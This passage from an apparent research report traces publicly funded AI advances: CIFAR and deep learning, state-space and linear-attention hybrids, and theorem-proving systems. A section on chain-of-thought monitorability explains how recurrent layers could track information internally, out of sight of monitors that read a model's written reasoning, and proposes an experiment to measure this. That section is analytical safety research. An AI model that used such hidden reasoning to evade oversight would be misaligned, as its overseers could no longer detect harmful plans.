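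Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh offered a way round the problem in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, published in 2006. They trained the network one layer at a time. The first layer was trained on images of handwritten digits, without labels identifying the digits, and learned patterns from which it could generate similar images. Its output was used to train the second layer, and so on. This quick first stage, now known as unsupervised pre-training, gave the network a good starting point, and a slower second stage adjusted all the layers together. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) credits the technique with finally making very deep networks trainable, and CIFAR's programme with helping to keep the research alive through the difficult years.

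CIFAR contributed little money to "A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets". The journal received the paper in June 2005, when CIFAR's programme was about a year old. The acknowledgements credit NSERC, two other Canadian funders and the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, and mention CIFAR only to note that Hinton was a fellow. Hinton and colleagues also thank LeCun and Welling for helpful discussions, which the programme was set up to encourage, but Welling had already published with Hinton in 2003, before it began.

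The 2006 work may have mattered most because of the people it attracted. Salakhutdinov was working at a Toronto bank in 2005 when Hinton, a former professor of his, met him on the street and offered to show him "something really cool", the layer-by-layer method. Salakhutdinov went back to university for a doctorate.

Hinton, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, dates Toronto's breakthrough in speech recognition to 2009. The neural networks ran on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that companies had designed for video games and that happened to suit this kind of arithmetic. CIFAR again contributed indirectly, by supporting Hinton and its network of members. CIFAR lists a 2013 speech paper from Hinton's group among the programme's results, but that paper relied on the LSTM, which Jürgen Schmidhuber, a researcher in Switzerland, helped invent in the 1990s.

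The result that won over the rest of the field came in October 2012, in the ImageNet competition. Programs had to identify what a photograph showed, choosing from 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) reports that the winning entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network had an error rate of only about 18%. The basic network had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million labelled images, which took five to six days on two graphics cards of a kind sold to gamers.

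Krizhevsky and colleagues left the unsupervised pre-training of 2006 out of the network for simplicity, though they expected it to help. They relied on plain backpropagation, a great deal of computation and several newer techniques, some of which also came from Hinton's group. One was a simpler artificial neuron, which made a small test network learn six times faster. Another was dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them.

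The reprint lists no funders. CIFAR is connected to the result through Hinton, Sutskever's time at the summer school, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures named after the institute. Krizhevsky had worked on CIFAR-10 as a master's student, and the team used it to test design choices before training the large network. The main ingredients were the ImageNet collection, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues in the United States had built without CIFAR's money, and the chips, which the games industry had paid for.

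The three winners set up a company in 2012, and Google bought it in March 2013, reportedly for US$44 million, after Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind had also tried to hire them. LeCun joined Facebook at the end of that year to run its new AI laboratory. Computer vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two. Salakhutdinov, who left for a job in Pittsburgh in 2016, told Hemmadi that Canada had missed out because the people driving the technology were all in the United States. In 2017 the federal government set aside $125 million over five years for AI, fifty times CIFAR's original commitment, partly to keep researchers in the country.

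### Would deep learning have arrived anyway?

Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, a Swiss institute in Lugano that belongs jointly to two universities, was close behind and in some respects ahead. In March 2010, the group's *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* showed that ordinary backpropagation could beat every published result on a well-known handwriting test, including those from unsupervised pre-training. The group trained its networks on graphics cards, which were more than 40 times faster than standard processors, and concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. In January 2011, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, reported record results on three image tests with a convolutional network, the type that later won the ImageNet competition. Krizhevsky and colleagues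 describe their design as somewhat similar to a network from this group.

Some of the Swiss money came from the federal innovation commission, for a project called "Intelligent Fill in Form". The grant was apparently meant to help computers handle paperwork, but it contributed to a record in recognising objects, which is a clearer case of capabilities spillover than anything in the Canadian programme. The Swiss work also makes it harder to judge how much difference CIFAR made, because other public funders would still have been supporting neural networks without it. However, the Swiss and CIFAR groups were not independent. One of the three Swiss records was on CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks owed a great deal to LeCun.

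Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) places the 2006 papers late in a history that starts decades earlier and includes a deep stack of networks trained without labels in 1991. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) argues that the only strictly necessary ingredients of the 2012 network were far more computation and some way of keeping the neurons' signals stable. Krizhevsky and colleagues call the ImageNet collection "the essential missing ingredient". Hinton wrote in the slides for one talk that deep networks work amazingly well given a lot of data, a lot of computing power and "a few technical tricks", but he also credited Canadian research with triggering the AI revolution.

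In a video that CIFAR (2025) made with them, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun say that the institute created a community when their approach was unpopular, and that ideas came from the collision of different viewpoints at its meetings. The video is publicity for their funder, which is a reason to discount their praise somewhat. Larochelle says that the network of people from the summer schools was very useful to a junior researcher whose work journals were rejecting. Bengio told Smith (2017), in *How Canada has emerged as a leader in artificial intelligence*, that it would have been easier to stop and follow the fashion of the day. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all had university posts, and Hinton at least had other grants, so they would probably have carried on without the programme. Their students had more reason to leave, and two of Hinton's students built the 2012 network with him.

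### How much sooner it came

Without the 2004 programme, Hinton's group might still have won the 2012 ImageNet competition using its other grants. Otherwise, Schmidhuber's group or another might have produced a similar result about a year later, or enough students might have chosen other subjects to delay the field by perhaps three years. If these outcomes have chances of 50%, 35% and 15%, the programme brought deep learning forward by about ten months on average. Someone who trusts the participants' account more might choose 20%, 40% and 40%, which gives 19 months. Someone who gives more credit to hardware might choose 80%, 15% and 5%, which gives under four months.

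Delays much longer than three years are hard to believe, because the experiment was getting cheaper so fast. The Swiss group estimated that the computing power one euro could buy was growing 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, or roughly 1.6- to 2-fold per year. At that rate, the same training run would have cost between a quarter and an eighth as much three years later. Researchers had access to the images, the competition ran every year, and the original run had needed only two consumer graphics cards.

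A ten-month delay in 2012 would not necessarily have delayed today's systems. Large language models also required faster chips, and the field might have caught up before those chips were available. But chip makers began designing for neural networks because of results like ImageNet, so the chips could also have arrived somewhat later.

### One success chosen in hindsight

All of this concerns a programme that people remember because it worked. It is some evidence about the counterfactual factor in the estimation formula, but almost none about *p*, the chance of success. Research Money calls Hinton's programme CIFAR's most notable success, and Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* counts it as one of 14 research programmes at the institute. One in 14 would still be too high an estimate of *p*, because nobody would be examining CIFAR's list without this programme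 on it.

Suppose funders around the world backed 200 unfashionable approaches in the same period, each with a 1% chance of transforming its field. The chance that at least one would succeed is 87%. If one did, historians would find a small grant, a few stubborn researchers and a sceptical profession, much as they would if each approach's chance had been 20%. Estimating the odds would require listing the programmes that funders started in, say, 2004, including those that ended quietly, and counting the successes. CIFAR may choose better than most funders. Two other CIFAR fellows, Gilles Brassard and Charles Bennett, won the 2025 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on quantum information. But a prize is much more common than a change in a whole industry.

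The Canadian case shows that a few million dollars for an unfashionable idea can precede a major change in AI, and that the warning time can be short. CIFAR renewed the programme in 2008, according to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*. A reviewer looking for spillover risk then would have found good results on handwritten digits and researchers who still had trouble getting papers accepted. Five years later, Google had bought the company formed by the winners of the 2012 ImageNet competition.

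## State-space models: from university research to commercial hybrids

Public agencies were funding state-space models when the large companies had already settled on the transformer, whereas the Canadian programme backed neural networks before those companies wanted them. By 2026 several large commercial models combined standard attention layers with state-space layers or with a closely related method called linear attention. Because the work is recent and most of it is public, the idea can be traced from the grants to the products.

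### Why attention becomes costly on long texts

The comparisons between tokens, whose number grows with the square of the length, account for only part of the computing resources a language model uses. The model reads a prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time. To avoid repeating all the comparisons for each new token, developers make it save the key and the value of every past token. A token's value is the list of numbers it passes on to later tokens whose queries match its key. The new token's query is then compared with each saved key only once.

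This store, the key-value cache, saves much computation, but it grows with every token and has to stay in the chip's memory while the model is writing. As conversations get longer, fewer of them fit on one chip. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) argue that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress what the model has read.

### A state of fixed size

A state-space layer does compress it. Its equations come from control theory, where engineers use them to describe systems that change over time. At step *k* the layer takes an input *u*, updates its state *x* and produces an output *y*:

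*x*ₖ = *A x*ₖ₋₁ + *B u*ₖ

*y*ₖ = *C x*ₖ

The matrix *A* controls how much of the old state carries over, *B* controls how the new input enters the state, and *C* controls what the layer outputs from it. Training determines the values of all three.

Suppose the state is a single number, *A* is 0.5, and *B* and *C* are both 1. The inputs 4, 0, 2 produce the states 4, 2, 3, and the inputs 0, 6, 0 produce 0, 6, 3. Both sequences end in the same state, so the layer will give the same outputs for any inputs that follow. A real layer's state holds millions of numbers that fade at different rates, which makes such matches rarer but cannot rule them out.

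NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on a large hybrid model, gives the layer dimensions needed to calculate the saving. Each attention layer stores 512 numbers for every token. Each layer of the other type, Mamba-2, keeps a state of about 2.1 million numbers however long the text is.

| Length of text | Comparisons needed to read it, per attention head | Numbers stored by one attention layer | Numbers stored by one Mamba-2 layer |
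|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | 2.1 million |
| 4,096 tokens | 8.4 million | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| 100,000 tokens | 5 billion | 51 million | 2.1 million |
| 1 million tokens | 500 billion | 512 million | 2.1 million |

The attention layer needs less memory than the state-space layer below about 4,000 tokens, but 244 times as much at a million tokens. In this model, 64 sets of queries share only two sets of keys and values. Without that sharing, the attention layer's stored keys and values would take up 32 times as much memory.

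For years the equations were of little use in neural networks because layers with a randomly chosen *A* learned poorly. Researchers then derived a special matrix that lets the state hold a compressed history of the input, which raised accuracy on a test of reading handwritten digits pixel by pixel from 60% to 98%. But the computation was very slow. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, solved this with a model called S4, which rewrites the special matrix as the sum of two simpler ones. This made the layer up to 30 times faster than its predecessor and cut its memory use up to 400-fold. Because *A*, *B* and *C* stay the same at every step, each output is a fixed weighted sum of past inputs, and a chip can compute all the outputs in parallel during training. S4 was the first model to do better than guessing at the task of determining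 whether a path connects two points in an image presented as a sequence of 16,384 pixels.

S4 was weaker on text, where some words matter much more than others, because its fixed matrices treat every token the same way. Gu and Dao's model, Mamba, computes *B*, *C* and a step size from the current token. The larger the step, the more of the state the token overwrites. In a model of about 350 million parameters, this change cut perplexity, a measure of error in predicting the next token, from 10.9 to 8.7. It also ruled out S4's parallel shortcut, so Gu and Dao wrote a new procedure suited to graphics chips. Mamba generated text four to five times as fast as a transformer of similar size, and with 3 billion parameters it matched transformers twice as large on language tests. Gu and Dao cautioned that they had tested only small models.

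### Linear attention and Gated DeltaNet

A second line of research started from the transformer and reached nearly the same design. Ordinary attention applies an exponential function to each query-key score before using it to weight the values. Because of the exponential, the model must compare a query with every key before it can combine the values. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) replaced the exponential with a simpler function applied to queries and keys separately. The model can then multiply each key by its value first, add the product to a single table, and use that table for every later query. The table is a state of fixed size, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the text, which is why the method is called linear attention.

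Katharopoulos and colleagues reported that their model generated small images 4,462 times as fast as a baseline transformer. Most of that gap arose because the baseline did not cache its keys and values. Gu and colleagues list a transformer that is 80 times as fast as that baseline on the same task, which cuts the advantage to 56-fold. The four- to fivefold figure for Mamba on text is closer to what a company would gain.

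A table of fixed size also fills up. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) found that linear attention with keys of 64 numbers started to make mistakes at about 60 stored pairs. They also linked the method to networks Schmidhuber had described in 1991. Their fix used the delta rule, a learning rule from 1960. Before writing a new value, the model looks up what the table already holds under that key and removes some or all of it. On Wikipedia articles, this lowered perplexity from 33.0 to 31.5, compared with 29.6 for a transformer. When the model carried its state across whole articles, perplexity was 29.4 with the delta rule and over 260 without it.

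The rule attracted little interest because each write depends on the one before, which made training slow. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) removed this obstacle with a technique from numerical mathematics published in 1985. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) then combined the delta rule with the kind of gate that Mamba-2 uses to fade old content. In the table below, *S* is the stored table, *k* and *v* are the new token's key and value, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The model computes *α* (how much to keep) and *β* (how strongly to write) from the current token.

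| Design | New state | Effect on what the model stored before |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | *S* + *vk*ᵀ | Keeps everything, until entries blur together |
| Mamba-2 | *αS* + *vk*ᵀ | Fades everything equally |
| DeltaNet | *S*(*I* − *βkk*ᵀ) + *βvk*ᵀ | Replaces what it held under the same key |
| Gated DeltaNet | *αS*(*I* − *βkk*ᵀ) + *βvk*ᵀ | Does both |

If a document lists a meeting at three o'clock and later moves it to five, the delta rule can overwrite the hour and leave the rest of the table unchanged. When an unrelated document begins, the gate can clear the whole table.

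Exact recall remained a weakness. Yang and colleagues hid a short code in a text of about 8,000 tokens and asked models of 1.3 billion parameters to repeat it. Gated DeltaNet succeeded 92% of the time and Mamba-2 30%. With a long random identifier in a text half that length, the rates fell to 28% and 5%. An attention layer can look back at the saved token itself, so developers who adopted these designs kept some attention layers.

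### A faster transformer from the same laboratory

Some of the researchers behind state-space models were also making ordinary attention more efficient. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) was published about six months after S4 and shares a senior author with it, Christopher Ré of Stanford. The researchers noticed that graphics chips computing attention spent most of their time waiting for data. An Nvidia A100 chip has a large main memory, which moves up to 2 terabytes a second, and a tiny on-chip memory that is roughly ten times as fast. Standard software wrote the whole table of query-key scores to the slower main memory and read it back.

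FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory and never writes it out. Attention divides each score by a total over its whole row, so Dao and colleagues keep a running maximum and total for each row and correct the partial result as each block arrives. The results match those of standard attention, apart from rounding. In one test the method did 13% more arithmetic but moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3, and it took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. A small version of the language model GPT-2 trained in 2.7 days, against 4.7 days with Nvidia's optimised software.

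FlashAttention also made longer inputs practical, which let a transformer beat guessing on S4's path-tracing test, with 61% accuracy, though S4 scored far higher. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, reports that the typical speed-up is two to three times, that the amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the input length, and that exact attention became about as fast as the approximate methods meant to replace it. FlashAttention therefore raised the standard that any alternative to the transformer, including S4's successors, had to meet.

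### Who paid

The acknowledgements in these papers name their sources of support, though not the sums.

| Work | Support named in the paper |
|---|---|
| Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2020 | Four grants from the Swiss National Science Foundation |
| Schlag and colleagues, 2021 | European Research Council; Swiss National Science Foundation; computers donated by Nvidia and IBM |
| Gu and colleagues (S4), 2021 | US National Institutes of Health, National Science Foundation and Office of Naval Research; the Moore Foundation; about 20 companies |
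| Dao and colleagues (FlashAttention), 2022 | The same three US agencies; the Army Research Laboratory; a Defense Department fellowship programme; about 20 companies |
| Gu and Dao (Mamba), 2023 | None |
| *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, 2024 | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab; the MIT-Google Program for Computing Innovation |
| Yang and colleagues (Gated DeltaNet), 2024 | Nvidia, where the lead author did the work as an intern |

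The grants' stated purposes vary in how closely they match the result. One National Science Foundation grant supported both S4 and FlashAttention. According to the University at Buffalo's *Beyond Sparsity*, its aim was to find new structures in linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and algorithms that exploit them. Rewriting S4's matrix as a sum of two simpler ones fits this aim exactly. The National Institutes of Health funding came through the Mobilize Center, which develops technology for biomedical research. If that money helped produce a component of commercial chatbots, it is a clear capabilities spillover.

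The European grant was different because its purpose was to advance general ability. The European Union's project page on CORDIS, *Recurrent Neural Networks and Related Machines That Learn Algorithms*, lists the delta-rule paper among the project's publications. The grant was for €2.5 million from 2017, according to Opendata, web and dolomites, a website with a copy of the EU's data. According to the project description on CORDIS, the project aimed to develop networks that can learn general programs and to study how they could control "sub-networks with fast weights", which is what the 2021 paper delivered.

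Public funding is most visible up to 2022. After that, company partnerships and then companies' own staff took over making the designs fast enough to use. Companies were already helping to fund the Stanford group in 2021, however, and no one can say how much of the credit for S4 belongs to a naval research office and how much to a chip maker. Mamba's lack of named funders is slightly misleading, since Gu and Dao had both worked on publicly funded projects at Stanford, and acknowledgements rarely mention who paid for an author's training.

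These were ordinary research grants, and none seems to have been meant to diversify AI architectures as a hedge. That makes them a fair guide to what happens when agencies fund good architecture research and publish the results.

### What developers adopted

Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026. It has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token, because it is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to only a few of its specialised sub-networks. Mamba-2 layers and a few attention layers sit between these sub-networks. The smaller Nemotron 3 Super has 40 Mamba-2 layers and 8 attention layers.

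Nvidia reports that the model produces 5.9 times as much text per chip as GLM-5.1, 4.8 times as much as Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times as much as Qwen3.5, all Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The test used prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 64,000. Nvidia ran its model on its own serving software and the others on a different program, which could account for part of the gap. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports independent tests in which the model was about three times as fast as comparable open-weight models. However, it scored lower than Kimi K2.6 on a combined index of ability, 47.7 to 53.9.

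Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid and uses only 17 billion parameters per token, less than a third as many as Nemotron, yet it was slower. Something other than the hybrid layers must explain that difference, such as the software or the technique of drafting several tokens at once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, similarly argues that nobody can credit a speed gain to the hybrid design alone without matched experiments.

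The Chinese company Alibaba first used Gated DeltaNet in a side model, Qwen3-Next. Raschka (2026) reports in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that Alibaba moved it into the main Qwen line with Qwen3.5 in February 2026, 14 months after Yang and colleagues published the design. Qwen3.5 alternates three Gated DeltaNet layers with one attention layer, so the 60-layer version has 45 Gated DeltaNet layers and 15 attention layers. According to Raschka, Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 20 layers of a refined Gated DeltaNet and 7 attention layers. Ant Group's trillion-parameter Ling 2.5 has seven layers of a simpler kind of linear attention for every attention layer.

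MiniMax, another Chinese developer, abandoned its hybrid design. Its early 2025 models used linear attention in most layers, but its M2 model, released later that year, returned to full attention throughout. MiniMax's researchers said the hybrid had matched full attention on the tests they used at the time but proved weaker at multi-step reasoning at larger scale. M2.5, released in February 2026, kept full attention and, by Raschka's account, was the most popular of that month's open-weight models on one widely used service. Moonshot did not immediately carry Kimi Linear into its flagship either, and Kimi K2.5 kept the attention-based design of the previous version. GLM-5 uses sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones.

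All of these are open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by some months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether these contain recurrent layers, which carry a state from token to token. A hybrid design might explain a closed model's low price for long inputs, but so might better software or sparse attention. The idea has reached large commercial products, but the evidence does not show that it has reached the frontier.

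### A cheaper transformer, and how much sooner it came

The clearest gain is lower running costs, especially for long documents and long answers. FlashAttention also cut the cost of training. There is little evidence that the new architectures make models more capable. Mamba appeared to match Transformers twice its size, but only in tests of models with at most a few billion parameters. None of the large developers described above dropped attention altogether, which suggests that they did not expect this advantage to hold at scale. Hybrids can handle longer inputs for the same money, which helps software agents that work for hours, but MiniMax's experience suggests that hybrids may lose some reasoning ability.

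However, a model's running cost has become harder to separate from its ability, because developers now improve reasoning by having the model write out a huge number of attempted solutions and rewarding the good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all training computation goes into writing these attempts, and that a hybrid cuts the computation needed to write them by two-thirds. Total training computation then falls by a third, so the same budget allows 1.5 times as much training. If algorithms and computing power together bring a 25-fold improvement each year (*r* = 25), that is worth about six weeks of progress. FlashAttention's 1.7-fold gain in training time would be worth about two months if it held in full at large scale.

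Most of this would probably have happened anyway. Two Google researchers, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats, published a way to save memory by computing attention in pieces about five months before FlashAttention, and Dao and colleagues thank them for discussing it. Dao's team also started from Nvidia's code. If there was a 10% chance that nobody else would have found the method by the date that matters, the expected effect is about six days.

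The hybrids also drew on many lines of research. Gu and Dao's Mamba paper listed several rival designs that kept a running state, including one from Microsoft. Yang and colleagues show that Mamba-2, several other recent models and a newer version of the LSTM update their states in nearly the same way. Longhorn was derived from a different formula, but its update is very close to the delta rule. Companies also had a strong motive to search for such designs, because the key-value cache takes up expensive memory on every chip that serves customers. If there was a 20% chance that nobody else would have found hybrids in time, the six-week estimate falls to about nine days.

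Even that may be too high, because the estimate should be compared with what developers would have used instead. Sparse attention, attention over a short recent window and shared keys all reduce the same costs, and MiniMax and the makers of GLM-5 sell competitive models without recurrent layers. The estimate could also be too low, because cheaper service may bring in more customers and so more money for training, which the formula doesn't include.

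The delta rule is the best argument for a larger effect. Like Sandberg's "sleeping beauties", it lay almost unused for three years after the 2021 paper, because no one had an efficient way to train it. University researchers with company money then found one, and within two years the rule was in a main commercial product line. A public agency that looked at the 2021 paper a year later would have seen a good result on small models and little sign of industrial interest, so it would have found the rule's influence very hard to predict.

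Hybrids are a better version of the existing kind of AI. Developers train them on the same text as transformers, in the same steps, and sell them for the same purposes. Flaws that come from the data or from how developers reward the model would carry over. The two types of layer do not protect against each other's faults, because every answer passes through both. Supporters of a diversity hedge would want separate systems that can check or replace one another, which hybrids do not provide.

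### Does a recurrent state make reasoning harder to read?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can read this text for signs that a model is planning something harmful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and safety institutes called this method promising but fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

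Part of Korbak and colleagues' argument depends on architecture. In a transformer, one token's hidden activations can influence a later token only at a higher layer. After the last layer, perhaps the 60th or 100th, the model has to output a token and start again from the bottom. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the network has layers, the model therefore has to put some intermediate work into text. Korbak and colleagues worry about designs that would remove this need, especially models that feed their hidden activations back into the network and so could reason at length without writing anything.

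A hybrid seems at first to do something similar. Each state-space layer passes its state to the same layer at the next token, so the hidden path continues for as long as the text does.

However, this path can do very little reasoning. In Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, the new token alone determines how the layer updates its state, so the layer cannot reach an intermediate conclusion and use it to decide what to do next. This also makes such layers fast to train, because a chip can combine the updates in pairs, as with a long chain of multiplications, and complete 1,000 of them in about ten rounds. By that measure, 1,000 tokens of hidden state add roughly ten consecutive steps of computation. An older recurrent network such as the LSTM can use its state to decide on the next update, but it has to process tokens one after another. As long as developers want fast training on parallel chips, they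 have a commercial reason to avoid the recurrent designs that would hide the most reasoning.

Yang and colleagues note that a slightly wider range for *β* lets DeltaNet keep track of a changing situation. For example, a number in the state can change sign every time a text mentions that somebody flipped a switch, so the state records whether the light is on without the model writing anything down. This is difficult for a transformer with a fixed number of layers when the input is long, and it does better if it writes out the intermediate results. Hybrids may therefore track some things internally that a transformer would have written out. Whether a monitor would miss anything important as a result is an open question.

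The indirect effects may be larger, and they conflict. When long answers take little compute, developers have less reason to shorten the written reasoning or move it into hidden numbers. But they can also train on many more attempted solutions, and Korbak and colleagues warn that heavy training of this kind could push the written reasoning away from ordinary language.

To separate the direct effect from the rest, researchers could train two small models on the same data, one with attention in every layer and one hybrid, and compare how many problems each solves when it must answer immediately. If the hybrid solves clearly more, it is doing more of its reasoning without showing it in its output. Training two small models costs little compared with a typical architecture grant, so an agency could ask for the result before renewing funding.

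## Neurosymbolic theorem proving and gains in reasoning

State-space layers mainly reduced the computation needed to process long texts. Supporters of neurosymbolic AI, which adds logic or search to neural networks, are more interested in better reasoning. Mathematics is a good test of whether their work improves general models, because a computer can check a proof and both specialised hybrids and general models have attempted hard problems since 2024.

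### How a network learns from a proof checker

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language. Its core, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from definitions, earlier results and a few axioms. Writing these proofs is slow because the kernel does not fill in steps that a human reader would find obvious. A neural network can write them instead, by reading the goal (what remains to be proved) and proposing a step. The proof assistant then returns a new goal or an error.

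Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers, *a* and *b*, is even. Formally, a number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself.

| Step the network proposes | Response of the proof assistant | What is left to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Write *a* as *m* + *m* and *b* as *n* + *n* | Accepts | Some *k* satisfies *m* + *m* + *n* + *n* = *k* + *k* |
| Take *k* = *m* × *n* | Accepts | *m* + *m* + *n* + *n* = *mn* + *mn* |
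| Rearrange the terms | Error | The same, so the search goes back two steps |
| Take *k* = *m* + *n* | Accepts | *m* + *m* + *n* + *n* = (*m* + *n*) + (*m* + *n*) |
| Rearrange the terms | Accepts | Nothing |

Choosing *m* × *n* is a legal but bad move, so the error appears only at the next step. A prover therefore also needs a search procedure that keeps several attempts open, and usually a second estimate from the network of how promising each goal is.

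Developers can train the network on the finished proof, which here provides three examples of a goal paired with a good next step. They can also use reinforcement learning to make the network more likely to repeat the steps of accepted proofs. In both cases the improved network proves harder statements, and those proofs are used in the next round of training. Nobody has to grade the proofs, and a false proof gets no reward even if it looks convincing.

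However, the checker only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be what the person meant. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translator leaves out "greater than 2", the prover can refute the formal statement in one line, because 2 is not the sum of two primes.

### Who paid for the proof assistants

Universities and public institutes built most of the older proof assistants. Inria, France's national institute for computer science, has developed Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025) since the 1980s. Lawrence Paulson started Isabelle at the University of Cambridge in 1986, and the Technical University of Munich later became a second centre for it. Lean, the system behind most of the recent AI results, instead began at a company, Microsoft Research, where Leonardo de Moura started it in 2013 using a logic close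 to Coq's. Microsoft made Lean freely available, and a non-profit organisation, the Lean FRO, now maintains it. The timeline on the Lean website records a donation from Harmonic, an AI company whose prover works in Lean.

Lean's value to AI developers depends heavily on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics maintained by volunteers, many of them university mathematicians. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) writes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that hundreds if not thousands of people have written its more than two million lines. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Loeffler acknowledges support from the European Research Council, so public money contributed to the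 formal statement of a problem that an AI company's model solved the following year.

Mathlib is close to what economists call a public good, something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be kept from using. Every user has a reason to let others pay for it, which is the usual argument for government funding, but a government that pays cannot choose who benefits. A number theorist and an AI laboratory download the same files, and the laboratory can then run the propose-and-check loop on thousands of chips.

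The laboratories would probably have found a substitute for Lean. In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a language model to write proofs in Metamath, an older system, and other early experiments used Isabelle and Coq. Replacing the whole tradition of proof assistants would have been harder, since Lean borrowed from Coq.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Google's AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a symbolic program that derives every consequence it can from a geometric figure. The program is fast and makes no logical errors, but it gets stuck when a proof needs a point or line that is not in the figure. For example, a simple way to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles is to add the midpoint of the third side. The language model proposes such additions, and the program then runs again on the new figure.

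Because there were very few formal geometry proofs to learn from, Trinh, Wu and He (2024) generated their own training data in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. They drew random figures by computer, let the symbolic program derive facts about them, then worked backwards from each fact to the points its proof needed. Points needed for the proof but not for stating the fact became examples of useful additions. After training on about 100 million synthetic examples, the system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the leading contest for school students. The best earlier program had solved 10, and an average gold medallist would solve about 26.

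AlphaProof covers other branches of mathematics and runs the loop in Lean. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was modelled on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A language model first translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, according to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper. Many of the translations were wrong, but this mattered little for training because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. For the hardest problems, it generated many variations and practised on them before returning to the original.

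At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, one point short of gold, and Google DeepMind (2024) called it the first AI result at silver-medal level. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have four and a half hours for each set of three. People also had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, which *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) calls "a kind of cheat on the input". Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

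### General models take the lead

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested an experimental general-purpose reasoning model on that year's Olympiad problems. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, without translators or a proof assistant, and human graders marked the results. The comparison with 2024 is imperfect because the problems were different. But a year after AlphaProof, the general models had neither of its two weaknesses, slowness and the need for human translators.

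By 2026, general models were also writing Lean. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days with limited human guidance. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that in September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote its results out fully in Lean.

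On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude had found under his guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted this proof, which took months of expert direction, with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Alpöge published no ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language.

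Mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks.

- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
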